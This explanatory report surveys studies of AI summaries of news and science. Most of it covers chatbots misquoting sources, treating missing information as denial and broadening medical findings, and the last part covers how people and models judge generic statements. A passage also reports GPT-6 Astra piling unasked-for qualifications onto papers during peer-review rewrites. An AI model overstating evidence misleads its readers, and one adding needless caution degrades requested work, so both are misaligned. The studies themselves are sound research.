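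In one answer, Perplexity treated a lack of information as a denial. The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked it whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about this on GPB's website and concluded that, according to the site, Musk had not. GPB's journalists pointed out that a site with no information on a subject can neither confirm nor deny it.

Another answer made a finding look weaker than it was. In ChatGPT's answer to VRT, climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. ChatGPT used the number of events recorded as the total instead of the number studied.

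Serious confusion of opinion with fact was more common than serious misquotation, with 176 answers against 128 in the study's raw counts. Misquotation here includes altered and misattributed quotations as well as invented ones. However, the share of answers with serious opinion problems ranged from 1% to 17% across the broadcasters that judged them, which could reflect differences in language, in the answers themselves or in the journalists' standards. The BBC and EBU have since published a toolkit that treats distinguishing opinion from fact as a separate criterion.

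The broadcasters also have an interest in the results, since they were judging how AI companies use their work. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU cited the 45% figure in July 2026 while calling for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news. The figure was a year old by then. It is also weak evidence about newer models, because it came from free products, including versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

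### A newer audit of news summaries

Xia, Batorski and colleagues report a more recent test in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026). In February and March 2026, they used the AI features built into the Chrome, Edge and Perplexity Comet browsers to summarise 13,777 political news articles from American outlets. This task is easier than those in the other two studies because the model is given a single article and doesn't need to find or combine sources.

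The researchers used GPT-5.5 as an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' output. It split the 41,331 summaries into sentences and compared each sentence with its source article. In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Edge did best, with 88.3% of sentences supported, and Chrome did worst, with 76.6%. The judge agreed with human labels on 94% of 880 sampled sentences.

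Xia and colleagues also examined the errors in that sample by hand. They estimate that about 5% of the inaccurate sentences, or less than 1% of all sentences, contained made-up claims. Most of the other errors came from imprecise rewording or from added background that was usually true. This supports Hagar and colleagues' view that invention is a minor problem when a model works from a document, and it draws on a much larger sample than their 40 answers.

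The errors seem to differ when AI writes the news itself. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) checked 100 published articles that a detector had labelled as AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled as human-written, and found hallucinated claims in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Typical errors were fabricated quotations, incorrect statistics and wrong dates. A detector cannot show what documents a model had, if any, so this is only suggestive evidence of a difference from the browser summaries.

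Xia and colleagues consider most of the browsers' errors minor, such as confusing singular and plural when attributing a fact. But this confusion can exaggerate the support for a claim, because changing "a critic" to "critics" makes one person's view look shared.

Their method may also miss some of the errors that Hagar and colleagues found. GPT-5.5 had to ignore references to an article's author, type, format or outlet before judging a sentence, so it could overlook a baseless description of the article. It also had to accept any sentence whose facts were all supported by the article, and it had no instructions on whether the sentence should still attribute a claim to its original speaker. If an article quoted a senator as saying that TikTok endangers national security, GPT-5.5 might accept a summary that stated this as fact.

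One of the study's more encouraging findings has a similar problem. When an article had a personal tone, which includes giving prominence to the author's opinions, the summary was more impersonal 73% of the time. But a summary can become more impersonal either by leaving out a columnist's opinion or by stating it as fact without mentioning the columnist.

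## Summaries of scientific studies: findings made broader than the paper

Medical abstracts usually state how far a claim applies, because they name the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the length of the study. News articles seldom do this exactly, so it can be hard to tell whether a summary has overstated their claims. Peters and Chin-Yee used medical texts of this kind to test whether chatbots keep findings within the limits researchers set. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, four from 2023 and six current in March 2025.

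Of these summaries, 4,300 were of 200 abstracts, 100 from four leading medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and 100 from four journals that cover many fields, such as *Nature*. The other 600 were of 100 full medical articles, each of which also had a summary by an expert in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

The study used three prompts. The simple prompt was only a request for a summary. The systematic prompt added the advice to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

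Two experts then labelled the conclusions in every original and summary as "restricted" or "generalised". A third labelled 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from, and mostly agreed with the first two. The agreement scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Three ways to broaden a finding

A text counted as generalised if it stated any result as a generic, in the present tense, or as advice.

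One abstract reported on patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis. Those given aspirin had significantly more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days than those given enoxaparin, another anti-clotting drug. LLaMA 3.3, an open model from Meta, wrote that the study suggests enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations. This summary turns the finding into a generic claim by omitting the patients' osteoarthritis and the 90-day period. The word "suggests" makes the claim more tentative but doesn't restore those limits.

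The paper's example of the shift to the present tense comes from a summary of an abstract about women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. In the abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". ChatGPT-4o changed the tense and also turned an association into a cause. The second error is arguably worse, but the coding scheme has no category for it.

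The shift to advice is the hardest to judge. One abstract said that its results supported "the use of the Mediterranean diet" for people who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for such patients, which is only slightly stronger. In another of the paper's examples, DeepSeek called a vein operation "a safe and effective treatment option", which contains no explicit advice. Shifts to advice were also rare. The older models made them in 1 to 10 of every 200 summaries.

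### Two ways of counting

Peters and Chin-Yee report a net count and a pair-by-pair count, which news reports tend to conflate. The net count is the number of summaries with a broad conclusion minus the number of originals with one. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, and 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them did, so the net count is 45.

The pair-by-pair count compares each summary with its own abstract. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 and narrowed 3, which again gives a net count of 45. The net count is close to the number broadened because ChatGPT-4o rarely narrowed anything. The two numbers differ more for Claude 2, whose net count on all 200 abstracts appears in the paper as zero, although it broadened 10 and narrowed 13.

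Percentages based on all the abstracts also understate how often a model broadened a conclusion when it could. Only 80 of the medical abstracts had no broad conclusion, and ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of these, or 60%.

The table shows how many of each model's summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Twenty of the abstracts themselves had one. The table leaves out the 100 general science abstracts because 88 of them already had a broad conclusion and the newer models did not summarise them.

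| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older models** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 | 51 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |
| **Newer models** | | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
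| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The paper concludes that newer models tended to do worse. With the simple prompt, this conclusion depends mainly on ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, while DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 both did better than GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2. The researchers tested most of the newer models through chat websites and the older ones in the table through a programming interface, so the two groups differ in more than generation.

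Claude's reputation for faithful summaries also needs qualifying. Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models, including ChatGPT-4.5, generalised significantly more than the abstracts, and that no Claude model did. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41. Their p-values were 0.064 and 0.047 respectively, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, and neither was below the paper's stricter threshold of 0.025 for this analysis.

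### What "nine times" means

The paper describes ChatGPT-4o's tendency to generalise as 9 times that of the abstracts, and LLaMA 3.3's as 39 times. Neither figure can be a ratio of percentages, because the abstracts generalised 20% of the time and even a model that always generalised would do so only five times as often.

The figures are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. For the abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion are 20 to 80, or 0.25. For ChatGPT-4o's summaries, they are 65 to 35, or about 1.86. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio, which is much larger than the ratio of the percentages:

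$$\frac{65/35}{20/80} \approx 7.4 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \frac{65\%}{20\%} = 3.25$$

The published figure is 9 rather than 7.4 because the statistical model behind it also accounts for differences between abstracts and between prompts. In terms of simple frequency, broad conclusions appeared about three times as often in ChatGPT-4o's summaries as in the abstracts, and about four and a half times as often in LLaMA 3.3's.

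The same caution applies to the study's best-known result, the comparison with experts. Across the 600 summaries of full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times those for the *Journal Watch* summaries. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as chatbots being five times more likely to oversimplify. But how much more often the models drew broad conclusions depends on how often the experts did. If 10% of the expert summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 35% of the models' summaries did, or 3.5 times as often. If the experts' rate was 30%, the models' would be about 68%, a little over twice as often.

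The odds ratio of 4.85 also averages over models with very different results. Four of the six sets of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, whose odds ratios ranged from about 2 to 6.5. ChatGPT-4o's was 17 and DeepSeek's was 29. The experts did not generalise significantly more than the articles they summarised. But they were specialists writing for doctors, and Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press officers might have done worse.

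Utrecht University's announcement of the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, itself overstates the study's findings. It opens by stating that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure, the highest in the study, is for LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt, and the researchers measured whether conclusions were broader than the original, not whether they were inaccurate.

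### Asking for accuracy

Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies made broad conclusions more common. The accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect varied widely between models. Broad summaries rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek and only from 50 to 56 for GPT-4 Turbo, and fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper's discussion mentions increases of up to 15 percentage points, but DeepSeek's was 41.

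Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to "ironic rebound" in people, who find it harder to avoid thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to. They stress that they haven't tested the idea in models. A more mundane possibility is that the prompt didn't mention scope. A model can avoid wrong numbers and names, as the prompt seems to require, and still write "lowers" where the paper has "was associated with a lower risk". This could explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it made the summaries worse.

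The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. At 0, the model always picks the word it gives the highest probability. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. With odds that much lower, a model that generalised 65% of the time at 0.7 would do so about 31% of the time at 0.

### A count of verb tenses

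For the four older models, the paper breaks the pair-by-pair counts down by type of shift. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo overgeneralised in 41 of its 200 summaries, and 41 summaries moved from the past to the present tense. Oddly, these two counts are identical in all eight combinations of model and prompt, and so are the corresponding counts for summaries that narrowed a conclusion. In six of the eight combinations, the number of shifts to a generic is larger than the total number of overgeneralised summaries. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, had 51 shifts to a generic, compared with its total of 41.

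The count for one kind of broad conclusion can exceed the total because the total includes a summary only if the abstract had no broad conclusion of any kind. For example, if an abstract already had a conclusion in the present tense, a summary that added a generic did not raise the total. At least 10 of GPT-4 Turbo's 51 shifts to a generic must have been left out of the total for this reason.

The match with tense follows from the definitions. Peters and Chin-Yee define a generic as a present-tense statement, and advice such as "should be considered" is normally in the present tense too. A summary that adds a generic, a present-tense conclusion or advice to a text that had none of these therefore adds the present tense. In practice, the headline counts measure how often a model wrote a present-tense conclusion where the abstract had only past-tense ones.

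The counts still matter, because many of the summaries that changed tense probably also became generics, as the blood-clot summary did. But Chen and colleagues' annotators often did not see a change of tense alone as a stronger claim, so some of the 41 are probably changes that most readers would not notice or mind.

The counts can also leave out a serious overclaim if it is in the past tense. In the invented headache trial, where 9% of those given the drug reported headaches, "Patients given the drug often reported headaches" would be counted as restricted. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers add hidden instructions to make models summarise studies in the past tense. That would bring the score close to zero, but the summaries could still contain overclaims such as "often".

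### Is a broader summary a worse one?

In the newsletter essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects to using abstracts as the standard of comparison. Grawitch argues that abstracts are compressed and defensively worded, especially in elite medical journals. Researchers routinely generalise in the discussion section, where they explain what their results might mean, and readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. If the abstract sets the limit, every reasonable inference beyond its wording counts as an error, and the study cannot separate exaggeration from ordinary scientific reasoning. Grawitch accepts that models drift from the wording of abstracts but does not think this shows that they distort the evidence.

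Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated part of this, stating that they did not assess whether any generalisation was warranted. They say they judged summaries by their faithfulness to the original because the user asked only for a summary. Peters also told Live Science that generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful" until it turns out to have changed the meaning.

Their best example of such a change is a summary of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The abstract concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg was better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and that it had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, but the abstract's conclusion does not mention safety. A doctor would also want to know that the drug was compared with a placebo, and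 for how long.

Grawitch's objection is strong against a count that depends on tense, but much weaker against a summary like this one. The *Journal Watch* results also count against it, because those experts too made findings useful to busy readers, without generalising significantly more than the articles.

### When the paper itself overstates

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* suggests that a paper's abstract is often less cautious than its discussion. The study used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to rate how strongly each of about 14,000 articles stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the eight journals studied, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the other two, which cover the humanities and social sciences, the sections differed little.

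This doesn't necessarily contradict Grawitch, because a discussion section can be widely speculative and still hedged in every sentence. But it matters when a paywall leaves a model with only the abstract. The model may then state a claim more firmly than the full article does, even if it summarises the abstract perfectly. The ratings come from a single model, and no human checked them. The stated reason is that the study concerns how models, not people, read the claims.

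Abstracts may also contain fewer hedges than they used to. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared machine-learning papers from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hedges such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words of abstract. With abstracts averaging 177 words, that is a change from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. The frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" hardly changed.

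Jang and colleagues consider this decline in hedging consistent with researchers using language models that remove caution, though they limit the claim to machine learning. Language models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The paper cites an estimate that they had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share holds for these conferences, the modified abstracts would need to contain almost no hedges to account for the entire decline. Hedging in the journal *Science* was also already falling between 1997 and 2021, according to an earlier count cited in the study of abstracts and discussions.

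James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, built a system that measures how much a paper overstates its results by comparing its claims with its evidence. Eight language models extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers and matched them with passages, tables and figures from the rest of each paper. The models then scored each claim, both with and without the peer reviewers' comments, from 0 for wording that the evidence fully supports to 1 for clear overstatement. As a check, two researchers rated 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

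James and colleagues tested whether the score responds to wording alone by rewriting a claim several times while keeping the evidence the same. The claim came from a paper on how a model's internal representations of sentences move during training.

| Wording of the claim | Overstatement score |
|---|---|
| Observations "suggest" that movement towards the origin is one of several dynamics | 0.1 |
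| "We find" that the representations move towards the origin | 0.2 |
| The analyses "indicate a consistent inward movement" that clarifies neglected regions | 0.6 |
| "We formally prove" that the representations converge at the origin | 0.85 |

Such a score could help settle Grawitch's dispute with Peters and Chin-Yee. If researchers scored summaries against the evidence in the full paper, a reasonable inference would score low even if it went beyond the abstract, and a faithful summary of an inflated abstract would score high.

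### Newer models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no direct replication of the study on current models. In an essay, Grawitch describes trying the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and not reliably seeing the same generalisations. Grawitch calls this result anecdotal because it involved only one article.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a retest, though it measured certainty instead of scope. Five mostly small models paraphrased 397 single-sentence scientific findings or rewrote them as newspaper reports. The study also used 800 sentences from radiology reports. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, assessed whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. Certainty changed in 38% to 64% of the paraphrased findings and in up to 75% of the newspaper versions. Most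 of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. People who judged a sample of the pairs agreed with one another only weakly, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the LLM judge matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did.

LLaMA 3.3, the only model in both studies, did worst overall in each. Claude did not stand out in the second study, which tested a small version, Claude 4.5 Haiku. It changed the certainty of 75% of the findings it rewrote as news, often by using stock phrases such as "Scientists have discovered". When it paraphrased radiology sentences, it raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five rounds of paraphrasing its own output.

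Belem and colleagues' results went against both pieces of practical advice from the earlier study. Always choosing the most probable word, which is what a temperature of 0 does, increased distortion, while instructions in the prompt reduced it but did not remove it. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so neither refutes the other. But the benefit of a low temperature and the harm of an accuracy prompt can't be treated as general facts about language models.

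Asking the newest models for accuracy can make them too cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had twelve models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT, so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs that analysed results, the originals had 0.04 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, and GPT-6 Astra's versions had 1.30. GPT-6 Astra also weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, and retracted 7.9%. No other model retracted more than 1%.

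Several of the models also received other instructions. When asked only to polish the text, they produced revisions with no more qualifications than the originals. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of reviewers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added as many qualifications as they did for peer review, and GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many. The accuracy prompt had the opposite effect in 2025, although revising a paragraph differs from summarising a paper.

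Two doctoral students compared GPT-6 Astra's changes with the full papers. Most of the added qualifications were of no use to a careful reader, but most of the retractions corrected claims or explanations that were overstated in the papers. Under Peters and Chin-Yee's standard, a summary that made such a correction would count as departing from its source, even though a reader who wants to know what the evidence supports would be better off with the correction.

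### Why models might do this

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may have picked up the habit from scientific writing. Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue in *Generalization bias in science* that scientists generalise automatically and often without noticing, so the text that models learn from would contain many examples. This can't be the full explanation, since the models broadened conclusions that were narrow in the abstracts.

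If models learn to overclaim from scientific prose, further training on it should make them sound more certain. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared seven science-trained models with the general models they were built from. Each model wrote short paragraphs about 2,500 scientific concepts from memory. The science-trained models scored slightly higher for certain-sounding language, with a median of 4.87 against 4.84 on a six-point scale. They also assigned lower probabilities to their own words, which the paper interprets as confident language masking internal uncertainty.

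That pattern is inconsistent: the paper's averages for individual models show both changes together in only three of the seven pairs. In the three pairs of larger models, the science-trained version was more confident internally, not less. Abu Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that certain-sounding language measures overclaiming. Their results give the hypothesis weak support at most.

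The other proposed cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a chatbot according to people's ratings of its answers. If raters prefer answers that sound confident and widely applicable, the model will learn to give them. Peters and Chin-Yee find tentative support for this in ChatGPT-4.5, which generalised less than ChatGPT-4o and was still a "research preview" when they tested it. But this is only one model, and its preview status is weak evidence of how much preference training it had received. The hypothesis also needs to account for Claude models, which generalised less than most despite also receiving preference training.

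*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models favour being helpful and decisive over expressing uncertainty. The hypothesis predicts this behaviour, but the finding does not identify its cause. A direct test would compare one model's summaries of the same abstracts before and after preference training. In another test, raters would choose between summaries that differ only in scope.

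Preference training could also push models towards caution, depending on who does the rating. Liao and colleagues asked AI reviewers to score rewritten paragraphs that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. The rewrites scored higher than the originals, and their scores fell when the researchers removed only the added qualifications. In a small study, human readers found the same rewrites harder to read and thought the authors sounded less certain.

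## "Mosquitoes carry malaria": how a rare property becomes a general statement

Most people accept the sentence "Mosquitoes carry malaria", although very few mosquitoes do. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" also seems true, yet fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it, as Cella, Marchak and colleagues point out in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (2022). Both sentences are generics, like many conclusions in chatbots' science summaries. A generic about a rare property can be true, but a reader who doesn't know the facts may assume the property is common.

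### What people accept and what they infer

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) tested these two tendencies separately, using invented animals so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. In the first experiment, as Cella and colleagues describe it, one group read generics such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had purple feathers. The other group was told that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the animals had a property and judged whether the generic was true.

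The first group's estimates averaged about 95%. In the second group, the percentages at which each person accepted the generic averaged about 70%. People who read a generic therefore assumed the property was more common, on average, than it was when other people accepted the generic.

The 70% is an average of the percentages at which people accept the generic, so the lowest percentage they accept can be well below it. Someone who accepts the generic at 50%, 70% and 90% scores 70, while someone who accepts it at every level, including 10%, scores 50.

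Cella and colleagues repeated the experiment with 112 American adults and again found a large gap. In a second study of 213 adults, some judged invented groups of people instead of animals, and the gap was just as large. This could help explain stereotypes, since a trait that few members of a group have may come to seem typical of the whole group.

The statistical model of the second study also shows that people vary widely in how readily they accept generics. It implies that a participant of average leniency had about a 10% chance of accepting a generic when 10% of the group had the property, and about an 82% chance when half did. A participant one standard deviation more lenient had an 82% chance even at 10%. So the claim that people accept generics on very little evidence is true of some people much more than others.

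### Two steps from rare to common

Suppose a naturalist finds that 30% of the lorches on an island have purple feathers and writes, "Lorches have purple feathers." Many people would accept that sentence. A reader who has never seen a lorch then concludes that nearly all of them have purple feathers. The reader's estimate is about three times the naturalist's figure, even though nobody made anything up. A language model summarising the naturalist's notes could also shorten "30% of lorches" to "lorches".

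Background knowledge limits the second step. Few people who read "Mosquitoes carry malaria" will conclude that 95% of mosquitoes carry it. Cella and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which generics about the dangerous properties of familiar things led to lower estimates of prevalence than other generics did. Overestimation should be worse when the subject is unfamiliar. In an example from Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015), someone who reads "parrots carry psittacosis" might reasonably assume that most parrots have the disease. People often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know, so they may be especially likely to make this mistake.

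Psychologists have several explanations for the reader's inference. One is that people usually use generics for common properties, so a listener with no other information assumes this property is common too. Another is that a speaker who meant "some lorches" would have said so.

Tessler and Goodman try to explain both steps. They propose that a listener starts with an estimate of how common a property is and raises it on hearing a generic. A speaker uses the generic if the true figure is closer to the listener's new estimate than to the old one. Most animals don't carry malaria, so a listener's starting estimate is close to zero. A speaker may therefore think that "Mosquitoes carry malaria" brings the listener nearer to the truth, even though the true figure is small.

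Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal question whether the gap is unique to generics. In *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, they object to averaging the accepted percentages. "At least one lorch has purple feathers" would score 50 by that method, although a single lorch is enough to make it true. Cimpian and colleagues found almost no gap for sentences with "most" (78% inferred, 77% accepted), but averaging may have hidden one, because "most" becomes true just above 50%.

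Reuter and colleagues instead asked people directly for the minimum percentage that would make a sentence true. With ordinary properties, they found gaps of around 10 percentage points for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically", and no statistically significant gap for generics. With dangerous properties, such as "deadly red feathers", they found a significant gap for all of these wordings and for generics.

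These results don't necessarily overturn the earlier ones, because people asked to name a minimum may state a stricter rule than they apply when shown a sentence and a percentage. But they mean that the size of the gap depends on how researchers measure it, and that adding "usually" won't stop readers from overestimating. It should still help, because participants' estimates for "most", "usually" and "typically" were well below those for generics.

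### Danger and distinctiveness

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie proposed in 2008 that people need little evidence to accept a generic about a dangerous or otherwise striking property. That would explain why they accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria". In Cimpian and colleagues' work with invented animals, people accepted generics about dangerous or distinctive properties more readily than generics about neutral ones, which supports Leslie's proposal. However, the descriptions of dangerous properties were also much longer. One described silver fur that sheds particles which make it impossible to breathe.

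Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, ran three experiments and concluded that danger makes people more willing to accept a generic, but perhaps by less than earlier work had suggested. Reuter and colleagues found no sign that people set a lower minimum for dangerous properties. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Katsos and Stockall (2019), in *Generalizing About Striking Properties*, cite an experiment in which people accepted striking generics like "Sharks attack people" 77% of the time, compared with 85% for those like "Ducks lay eggs" and 96% for those like "Tigers have stripes".

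Carrying malaria is also distinctive of mosquitoes, since an insect that carries it is almost certainly a mosquito. Psychologists call how strongly a property distinguishes a group from similar groups its cue validity. This differs from prevalence, the share of the group that has the property. More lions are male than have manes, but being male doesn't distinguish lions from other animals, and people accept "Lions have manes" while rejecting "Lions are male".

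Ryu, Yang and Park (2022), in *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint*, measured how people combine the two. To measure prevalence, they asked questions such as "Suppose you encounter a duck X. How likely is it that X lays eggs?", with answers from 0 to 100. To measure cue validity, they asked how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck, on a scale from −3 (very unlikely) to +3 (very likely). Other participants rated how acceptable each generic was, from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept). For the 64 generics that attribute a property to a group, this formula fitted the ratings best:

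$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01PC$$

Here A is acceptability, P is prevalence and C is cue validity. If a property has a prevalence of 5 and a cue validity of 2, people should lean towards accepting the generic:

$$-1.81 + 0.20 + 2.32 - 0.10 = 0.61$$

If the property is equally rare but has a cue validity of −1, they should firmly reject it:

$$-1.81 + 0.20 - 1.16 + 0.05 = -2.72$$

The last term in the formula makes cue validity matter less as prevalence rises. The table shows predicted acceptability at three levels of prevalence. The published coefficients are rounded, so the figures for common properties are approximate.

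| Prevalence | Cue validity 2 | Cue validity −1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | −2.72 | 3.33 |
| 50 | 1.51 | −0.47 | 1.98 |
| 90 | 2.31 | 1.53 | 0.78 |

The formula uses the prevalence people expect, which can be far from the real one. Participants' prevalence estimates averaged 69 for sentences like "Ducks lay eggs", although only female ducks lay eggs. People may therefore accept some generics about minority properties partly because they overestimate how common the properties are.

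Applying the formula to the invented drug trial suggests which rare side effects are most likely to become general statements. Suppose 9% of patients reported headaches, which many drugs cause, and another 9% reported blue-tinged vision, which very few drugs cause. If headaches had a cue validity of −1, "The drug causes headaches" would score −2.52. If blue-tinged vision had a cue validity of 2, "The drug causes blue-tinged vision" would score 0.69. This is an extrapolation, since Ryu and colleagues didn't test sentences about drugs, but it suggests that a distinctive side effect can seem more worth stating in general terms than an equally common but less distinctive one.

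### How language models judge generics

Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, put Ryu and colleagues' questions to twelve language models. Six were small open models, four were larger, including GPT-4.1, and two were reasoning models from 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash. The models rated the 84 sentences from the original study, 20 of which place one group inside another ("Dogs are mammals"). They also rated 732 naturally occurring generics that have no human ratings.

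The models combined prevalence and cue validity much as people do. In 43 of 48 analyses, prevalence mattered less when cue validity was high. Only 14 of those 43 results were statistically significant, but no analysis showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The two factors explained 55% of the variation in people's ratings of the original study's property sentences and 3% to 42% of the variation in the models' ratings, depending on the model. Some of that difference may be noise, because each model gave a single whole number, while the human ratings were averages over many people.

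Abassy and colleagues also found that models gave higher ratings when a property was characteristic of a group as well as common in it. For example, most Canadians are right-handed, but people and most of the larger models reject "Canadians are right-handed", because right-handedness has nothing to do with being Canadian.

Every model identified carrying malaria as more alarming than having stripes, but the models were no more likely to accept a generic about a rare property when that property was alarming. Leslie's theory predicts that they would be. However, Abassy and colleagues report that a 2026 experiment by Hermans and colleagues found that danger affected people's judgments only when a property was neither very rare nor very common. The models' responses may therefore be closer to people's judgments than to the theory's predictions.

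The best predictor was how factually accurate the model considered the sentence. The researchers had found this factor by asking the six small models to explain their ratings. Explanations that ended in rejection often contained words such as "incorrect", "misleading" and "generalization", while those that ended in acceptance often contained "correct" and "accurately".

It isn't surprising that factual accuracy predicts acceptability, since the two questions are very similar and use the same −3 to +3 scale. The models did distinguish them, rejecting up to a quarter of the sentences they rated as accurate. But their accuracy ratings also rose with how common and how characteristic the property was, so the link between accuracy and acceptability leaves unexplained much of why models rate a generic as accurate.

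### Changing a model's internal state

Correlations between ratings can't show that a factor influences a model's judgment, so Abassy and colleagues also intervened inside the six small models. As a model reads a text, it produces long lists of numbers, called hidden states, that determine what it writes next. The researchers recorded these while each model answered questions about prevalence, cue validity and the other factors. For each factor, they looked for a direction (a pattern of changes across the numbers) that went with higher ratings for that factor when the others stayed the same.

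They then asked the model how acceptable a generic was and, at the end of the question, added one of these directions to its hidden state. As a control, they added a random direction of the same size. They did this with 200 generics for each model and measured how much the acceptability rating changed.

Pushing along the factual-accuracy direction raised the rating by 0.59 to 2.50 points per unit, depending on the model. The prevalence direction raised it by 0.47 to 1.82 points, and the strikingness direction by 0.22 to 0.51. Random directions changed it by at most 0.11 points.

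A direction might encode only a tendency to answer with a high number. The researchers could check this with a factor called overreach, for which a high rating means that a sentence claims too much. If the overreach direction encoded only high numbers, adding it should have raised acceptability, but it lowered it in all six models.

These pushes can be larger than the normal differences between sentences. In a second test, the researchers therefore swapped values between sentences with low and high ratings for a factor. Swapping the values for factual accuracy shifted acceptability by up to 1.79 points, although it had no clear effect in one model, Gemma. Swapping the values for strikingness never shifted acceptability by more than 0.07 points. This is good evidence that small models use something like factual accuracy when they rate generics and make almost no use of how alarming a property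 is. It is unknown whether the same is true of larger models.

A model that works this way should not turn a rare side effect into a general statement just because the effect is frightening. It might do so if the effect is distinctive, since cue validity raised acceptability in both tests and all six models.

### Reading generics as universal

After accepting a generic, a reader or model may treat it as covering few cases or many, and people often treat it as covering all of them. In *Do ducks lay eggs?*, Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues found that many people judged even "All ducks lay eggs" to be true, though fewer than accepted "Ducks lay eggs".

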